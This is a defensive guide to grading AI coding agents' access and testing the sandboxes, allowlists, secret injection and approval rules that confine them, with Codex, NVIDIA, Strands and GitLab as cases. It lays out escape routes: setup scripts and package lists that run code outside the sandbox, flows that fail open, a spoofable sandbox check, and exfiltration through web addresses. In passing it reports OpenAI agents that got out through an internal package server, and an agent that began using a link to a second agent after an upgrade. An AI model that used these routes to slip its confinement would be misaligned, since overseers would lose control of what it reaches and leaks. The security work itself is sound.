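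*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo, the set of prompt injection tasks also used to test AgentCap. The loss could be larger for a group of agents that constantly exchange text from strangers. A company can estimate it by running FIDES so that it records labels but blocks nothing, then counting how many legitimate actions the rules would have blocked.

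## Lowering a high grade and testing the limits

Labels that travel with data can restrict what an agent does with a stranger's text, but they don't change its grade. The coding agent grades high because it can run programs through its tests and fetch any public web page. To lower the grade to medium, the company has to remove one of those two abilities. It might consider five changes:

| Change | What it removes | Work it prevents | Risk that remains | Grade |
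|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the network after setup | Open reach while the agent works | Looking up a new page or adding a package during the task | Hostile material downloaded during setup, and damage to files | Medium, if the agent can't run programs until the network closes |
| Narrow the allowlist | Every site except the date library's documentation | Reading bug discussions on github.com | Hostile text on the permitted site, or a takeover of a listed service | Medium |
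| Replace the tools that run code | Command execution | Testing its own fixes | Leaks of the repository through web addresses | Medium |
| Give web access to a second agent behind a relay | The coding agent's own fetch tool | Reading pages that the relay doesn't list | Hostile text in the pages that come back | Medium, for each agent and for the pair |
| Ask a person to approve each connection | Nothing | Working unattended | A careless or deceived approver | High |

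A narrow allowlist is usually the restriction that limits a bug-fixing agent the least. The coding agent could still run its tests and read the library's documentation, which is all it needed for the invoice bug.

### Closing the network after setup

Many tasks need the internet only at the start. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes outbound Workers, small programs that intercept every web request leaving a sandbox. Their rules can change while the sandbox runs. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox downloads its dependencies from GitHub and npm (the public registry for JavaScript packages), then loses outbound access.

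Opening the network for less time reduces the risk, but the grade is based on the part of the session with the most access, so an agent that can run programs while the network is open still grades high. The simplest solution for the coding agent is a fixed script that downloads the library's documentation before the model starts. The agent then reads the saved copy and has no fetch tool, so it grades medium. If the agent needs a page that the script didn't download, someone has to run the setup again.

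The company could instead let the model choose which pages to fetch. The agent would start with only the fetch tool, then lose it for the rest of the session and gain the editing and testing tools. Each phase gets a medium grade, and the switch has to be one-way, as in Meta's Rule of Two. But if the next session starts with the fetch tool and the same repository, the agent can send out whatever its programs saved there in the previous session. The fetching phase therefore needs to run without access to files that the testing phase wrote.

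A malicious package could still run its code during setup, so the company should install packages before copying any private files into the sandbox.

### Narrowing the allowlist

Restricting the fetch tool to the date library's documentation site lowers the agent's grade to medium if the site passes the test for limited reach. Which hosts the agent can reach also depends on how the allowlist entry is written. According to OpenAI, a plain host name in Codex matches only itself, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not example.com, and `**.example.com` matches both. Some sites give each user a subdomain to publish on, so a wildcard can admit pages that strangers control.

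Giving an agent a cached copy of the web is another way to limit what it can reach. OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff so that web results come only from OpenAI's cache, and staff can't select the mode that removes the sandbox. The agent may get an outdated page, and the page can still contain hostile instructions.

Even a short list of approved services leaves something to attack. InfoQ points out that ordinary software also depends on such services, but a coding agent can reason about how to exploit them. This is a reason to remove entries the agent no longer uses, even if they look harmless.

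Exceptions can also undo a narrow list. For a specific need, OpenAI suggests a rule that lets commands that start a certain way run outside the Codex sandbox, which it says is often better than widening access for everything. The sandbox's network limits don't apply to those commands. If the rule covers a package installer that can contact any site, the agent has open network access again and its grade is high.

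### Replacing the tools that run code

The coding agent has no tool called a shell, but its test tool runs code, so the company would have to remove that tool. The build server also runs the files the agent edits, so the company would have to remove the editing tool too and have the agent propose its changes as text for a developer to apply. The agent would then get a medium grade, since it could still fetch any page but couldn't run anything.

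Replacing the shell with fixed tools would lower the grade to medium, but the agent could no longer test its fix, and it could still leak the repository through the fetch tool. Fixed tools suit agents that don't need to run code, such as one that searches a repository and answers questions about it.

A restricted shell falls between a fixed tool and a full shell. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes one that can't start other programs. Its commands run inside the developer's software, and every file, network or credential operation passes through a component called the Kernel, which applies the developer's policy. The shell starts with no files, network access or credentials, and the developer adds what the agent needs.

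For the coding agent, the developer might add the source code folder in "copy" mode, which gives the agent a snapshot and leaves the real files alone. If the developer sets up the shell with a configuration file, the default is "copy", but the Python and Node.js interfaces default to "direct", which exposes the live files. A reviewer therefore needs to check which mode the code sets.

Strands Shell couldn't run the invoice tests, because the test program is separate from it. It can run Lua scripts, though, so if the agent can write them, a reviewer should still record command execution. The lower grade would then come from the network policy. If the policy permits no addresses, or only sound ones, the agent's grade is medium. If the developer permits every address beginning with "https://", the agent has open reach. That setting also disables a guard that blocks requests to the company's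 internal addresses.

Strands Agents calls the product "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". It doesn't protect against an attacker who exploits a memory flaw in the shell's own engine, and its limits on processor time and memory are best-effort. The guide recommends adding a container or a small virtual machine when an untrusted customer runs hostile code, but says a coding agent working on a repository needs neither. That seems too relaxed for an agent that reads strangers' web pages, because a successful prompt injection lets an attacker run commands in the same shell.

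### Moving web access to a second agent

Moving the fetch tool to a second agent lowers the coding agent's own grade, but the pair still gets a high grade unless they communicate through a mediated channel, such as the relay that accepts only page numbers.

If the coding agent only has to read 20 known pages, it doesn't need a second agent. A fixed tool that takes a number and returns the matching page would protect the data equally well and cost less to run. A second agent is worth having when finding the answer requires a search. The relay might accept requests chosen from a short list, such as "find the latest version of the date library". The second agent could then browse freely without seeing the company's code, although its answer could still contain hostile text.

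### Approving each connection

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions doesn't lower its grade, but many companies rely on approval. NVIDIA recommends it for every action that would break the isolation rules, and says that approving an action once is not enough to allow it repeatedly. A second connection to the same site may carry very different data from the first. NVIDIA also acknowledges that repeated requests slow developers down and can lead them to approve risky actions without reading them.

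To reduce the number of approval requests, NVIDIA suggests a tight allowlist for the usual destinations, user approval for others, and a company-wide blocklist that users can't override. It calls this a good balance between security and function, and for many teams it probably is. But the agent still has open reach, because users can approve any site that isn't blocked. It grades medium only if the software refuses unlisted sites without asking.

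GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* says that developers should check each command before approving it. They should confirm that the command fits the task, that its arguments contain nothing unexpected, that any network request is necessary, and that file paths, including the targets of any links, stay within the expected folders. Few people will do all of this every time an agent reruns the tests. Administrators can let users approve a tool once for a whole session, which saves time but drops the later checks. In headless mode, which runs without an interactive user, GitLab's command-line tool approves every call automatically. An agent that waits for permission on a developer's laptop may therefore act immediately in an automated job.

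### NVIDIA's mandatory controls and Codex's defaults

NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code. NVIDIA chose them to stop the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible:

1. Block connections to arbitrary sites. This prevents an attacker from taking data out or controlling the machine remotely without a further exploit.
2. Block writes outside the agent's workspace. Some files outside it run automatically, and others tell programs where to send data, so changing them can let an attacker's code escape the sandbox or survive a restart.
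3. Block writes to agents' configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can start programs that often run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned one in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it.

The first control can lower a grade. The other two help keep it low, because an offline agent that can edit such files could plant code for a program with internet access to run. Under the third control, NVIDIA rules out agent edits to configuration files even with user approval, so a person who wants to change one has to edit it by hand.

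The guidance then arranges access in tiers. A company-wide blocklist protects critical files regardless of what users approve. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions come next, such as permission to read the one key a job needs. The software denies everything else unless a person approves it case by case.

OpenAI's defaults for the Codex sandbox, which it described in November 2026, meet much of this list but depart from it where developers would notice most:

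| Activity | NVIDIA's advice | Codex default | Cost or reason that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting outside sites | Only known-good sites (mandatory) | Off | Downloading dependencies needs extra access |
| Writing files | Only in the workspace (mandatory) | Only in the workspace | Codex can edit code without asking each time |
| Changing configuration | Never (mandatory) | Folders such as .git and .codex are read-only | This protects Git hooks and Codex's own settings |
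| Reading files | Only in the workspace (recommended) | Anything the user can read | A stricter rule would break many ordinary workflows |
| Separating the machine | Virtual machine (recommended) | Operating-system limits on the user's own machine | Rebuilding a developer's set-up in a container can take work |

With these defaults, Codex can run programs but can't contact outside sites from the sandbox. It gets a medium grade if its web search uses the cache and no program with internet access automatically runs the files Codex edits. The folders that OpenAI lists are examples, so a reviewer should check separately whether Codex can change the configuration files of other agents in the same workspace.

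Running an agent in the user's own environment makes some limits harder to build. On Windows, OpenAI considered running Codex at a low "integrity level", which stops a process from writing to most files. For Codex to edit the workspace, the workspace would have needed the same low label, which would have let every other low-integrity process on the machine write there too. OpenAI rejected the idea because it would have weakened the protection of the developer's code.

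### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Several measures reduce the harm an agent can do without changing its grade, such as blocking it from reading secrets. According to OpenAI, a Codex permission profile can make named files, or all files matching a pattern, unreadable while leaving the workspace writable.

Sometimes the agent needs to use a secret, for example to read a private bug tracker. Secret injection lets it do so without holding the key:

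1. The company stores the key outside the sandbox and links it to one destination.
2. The agent sends its request without the key, or with a placeholder.
3. Software outside the sandbox checks the destination.
4. If the destination is the approved one, the software adds the real key and forwards the request.

OpenAI calls this feature domain secrets in its hosted shell. The model receives only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and OpenAI says the real value never appears in the model's input. Cloudflare does the same with outbound Workers, which can also use a different key for each sandbox. Strands Shell adds the key only to the original request and removes it if the website redirects the request elsewhere, so that an attacker can't use a redirect to collect the key.

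Cloudflare compares this with the usual alternatives. An ordinary key in an environment variable is simple, but a hijacked agent can leak it. A short-lived token tied to the agent's identity limits the damage, but many services don't support such tokens. A company can build its own proxy, though intercepting all of a sandbox's traffic efficiently is difficult. Cloudflare sells a product that solves these problems, but Goel's experiment supports its objection to ordinary keys, since removing secrets from environment variables stopped every leak in that experiment.

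Injection stops an agent from reading the key but not from using it. Cloudflare's first example adds a key to every request that the sandbox sends to github.com. A hijacked agent could use that key to publish code if the key permits publishing. The company should therefore give the key as few rights as possible.

The destination also has to keep the key private. OpenAI's sample code calls a public test page that returns the headers it receives, including the one containing the key. For OpenAI's claim to hold in this example, its software must also remove the key from the reply. A company that builds its own injection system could easily overlook this step.

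### Limiting request types and keeping logs

Software outside the sandbox can also restrict the kinds of request the agent makes. A GET request normally retrieves data, while a POST request normally submits data. Cloudflare gives an example of a rule that allows only GET requests and refuses all others, keeping a record of them. In NVIDIA's tutorial for OpenShell, its sandbox software, a policy allows reads from a service but blocks writes to it.

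Such a rule would stop the agent from posting a comment with an injected key. The agent's reach would still count as open rather than limited, because it could send data out in the web addresses it requests. The rule can also block legitimate work, such as downloading code over the web with Git, which normally uses a POST request.

Logs help people notice when an agent's real access no longer matches its recorded grade. OpenAI advises developers to record the hosts an agent requests and the destinations it contacts in each session, and to review these records periodically. A sudden series of long, meaningless web addresses from the coding agent would deserve a closer look, although the data would already be outside the company by the time anyone looked.

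### How to test the limits

A setting can be correct on paper and have no effect, so a reviewer should test the limits before recording a lower grade. The test has five steps:

1. Confirm that the sandbox is active.
2. From inside it, try a harmless connection that the policy permits.
3. Try a harmless connection that the policy forbids.
4. Repeat the two connections for every tool that runs outside the sandbox.
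5. Read the logs and match each attempt to an entry.

For the first step, the reviewer can try to save an empty file in a location that the sandbox should block but the user's account can normally write to. If the account couldn't write there anyway, a failed save wouldn't show whether the sandbox works.

The reviewer needs both the second and third steps because a forbidden connection might fail due to the policy or a broken network. A successful permitted connection rules out a broken network. The reviewer can use the company's own public home page for the forbidden attempt, so that no outsider receives anything.

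Suppose the company has restricted the coding agent's fetch tool to the documentation site. The test process runs in a sandbox with no network, so it should fail to reach any site, even the documentation site. No permitted connection exists there to show that the check works, so the reviewer should also run the same check outside the sandbox. The fetch tool should return a documentation page and refuse the company's home page. If the reviewer tested only the sandbox, they would miss an unrestricted fetch tool and wrongly grade the agent medium.

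The reviewer should test the limit with fixed scripts or requests sent straight to the tool, rather than by asking the model to try a forbidden site, because the model might decline and leave the limit untested. Name lookups need a separate check.

Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* similarly recommends attempting the connection from the sandbox and then reading the policy log, which it warns is separate from the organisation's audit log. If a connection succeeds but leaves no entry in the policy log, the traffic may have taken a route that the policy doesn't cover. If the policy limits request types, the reviewer should also try a permitted read and a forbidden write on a test account at the same service.

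### GitLab's sandbox as a worked case

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs automated agent tasks, called flows, on runners, the machines that carry out a project's automated jobs. A sandbox built on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime checks each flow's web requests against a list of domains. GitLab documents the sandbox's gaps with unusual openness, which makes it a good case for practising a review.

GitLab lists four destinations that a flow can always reach and administrators can't remove: the flow's own machine, the Docker host, the customer's GitLab site and the service that directs the flow. For customers of the public service, the GitLab site is gitlab.com, which fails the test for limited reach just as github.com does. A flow on the public service that can run commands therefore grades high even if the administrator permits no other domain.

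A company that hosts its own GitLab site is in a better position, because the site can pass if outsiders can't read what a flow posts there and the flow can't use the site to start jobs that contact the internet. The reviewer must also check what the Docker host offers.

Administrators can turn on a recommended list of well over a hundred domains, which is off by default. The list includes github.com and general file storage from Amazon and Google, where any customer can create a space to receive files. GitLab warns that data could leak out through these domains. Any flow that can run commands gets a high grade when this list is on.

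Projects can also change the policy. In flexible mode, the sandbox adds a project's permitted domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, it ignores them. Both modes apply a project's blocked domains, since those can only narrow the list.

#### The setup script

A project can specify a setup script to install what a flow needs. GitLab explains that this script runs before the sandbox starts and can read all the flow's variables, including the access token of the user who triggered it. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect what runs with another user's token.

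The platform reads the configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a change has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab also advises projects to keep the script short and to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to the configuration file. The same approval should cover the files that the script uses. GitLab's example script installs every package listed in requirements.txt, so an agent could get code to run outside the sandbox by adding a malicious package to that list, without changing the script.

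#### Flows that continue without protection

The sandbox needs its software in the flow's container image and permission to create isolated areas on the runner. If either is missing, the flow continues by default without the sandbox. GitLab warns that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected." The job log shows a warning, but the network policy does not apply, and the flow can contact any site its runner can reach.

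GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project below, and those projects can't turn it off. The setting only checks for a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script can give that name to any program, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation there. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner or a similar network limit around the job. A reviewer who finds a custom image should look for that network limit and base the grade on it.

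By contrast, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the service that works out the rules has a persistent error. But if nobody has set a rule for a tool, the default is to always allow it. An agent can therefore have a full set of tools because nobody has configured its permissions.

The drawback of strict failure is that a fault in the safeguard stops the work. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) records an incident in which projects with the default configuration couldn't start flows while sandboxing was active. A recent change to that configuration required a kind of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. Custom set-ups were unaffected, and GitLab released a fix. An outage like this can tempt a team to turn off its sandbox. A team that does so should turn it back on afterwards and repeat the test.

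#### What GitLab's test found

GitLab published a test flow that checks the sandbox from inside. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output, without choosing the checks or interpreting the results. One script makes 14 checks of the settings, file access and network. The report begins with a line on whether the sandbox was active, which depends partly on whether an attempt to write outside the permitted folders was blocked. The default image runs as root, the most powerful account, so if that write was blocked, the sandbox must have blocked it.

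GitLab ran the test in both modes on 16 October 2026, and again in flexible mode on 17 November with an updated version. All 14 checks gave the expected result each time. The network checks covered five domains:

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Allowed | Allowed | Always available |
| registry.npmjs.org | Allowed | Allowed | On the recommended list |
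| pypi.org | Blocked | Blocked | On the project's blocklist |
| example.com | Allowed | Blocked | The project's allowlist counts only in flexible mode |
| httpbin.org | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

Pypi.org was also on the recommended list, so the result confirms that a block overrides a permission. The last row is the control, a site nobody had mentioned anywhere. Every refusal gave the same message, so a reviewer has to read the settings to learn which rule caused it.

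The test didn't cover traffic to the flow's own machine or to private networks, which doesn't pass through the proxy, so it doesn't show which internal services a flow can contact. This gap is serious because the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face got out through an internal package server. The test also couldn't check the rule against reading login keys, because the default image has no folder of keys to read. And the flow's GitLab token is available inside the sandbox, so a hijacked flow could use it on the GitLab site even when all 14 checks pass.

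### When an agent needs a new grade

A grade describes the access an agent had on the day of the review. Five kinds of change call for a new one:

| Change | What the reviewer should check | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Whether it runs code or sends data out | A tool that comments on public bug reports |
| New plugin | Which tools it adds, and whether they run outside the sandbox | A plugin that includes its own web search |
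| New destination | Whether outsiders can collect data there, and whether it forwards requests | An allowlist entry for github.com |
| New credential | What the agent can now read, change or publish | A key that turns a read-only site into one where it can post |
| New linked agent | The grade of the whole group | A support agent that sends it bug reports |

Some of these changes happen without anyone editing the agent. A product update can add tools by default, and a listed website can start accepting uploads. A colleague might set an editor to run code automatically when a file changes, which could give an offline agent a route to the internet. A new container image or setup script can remove the sandbox, so the test also needs repeating after those changes.

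A model upgrade doesn't change the grade, but it is a good time to check the list of linked agents, because Anthropic's incident-response agent began using its link to a second agent only after an upgrade.

Reviewers are more likely to hear about a change if the company's normal process requires their approval. On GitLab's platform, the rule that sends configuration file changes to a security reviewer also covers new permitted domains, so the reviewer can update the grade before the agent gains access. The group's settings are changed outside that file, so the rule doesn't cover them. A group owner who switches from strict to flexible mode changes the policy for every project in the group that uses the platform, and all of those projects' flows may then need new grades.
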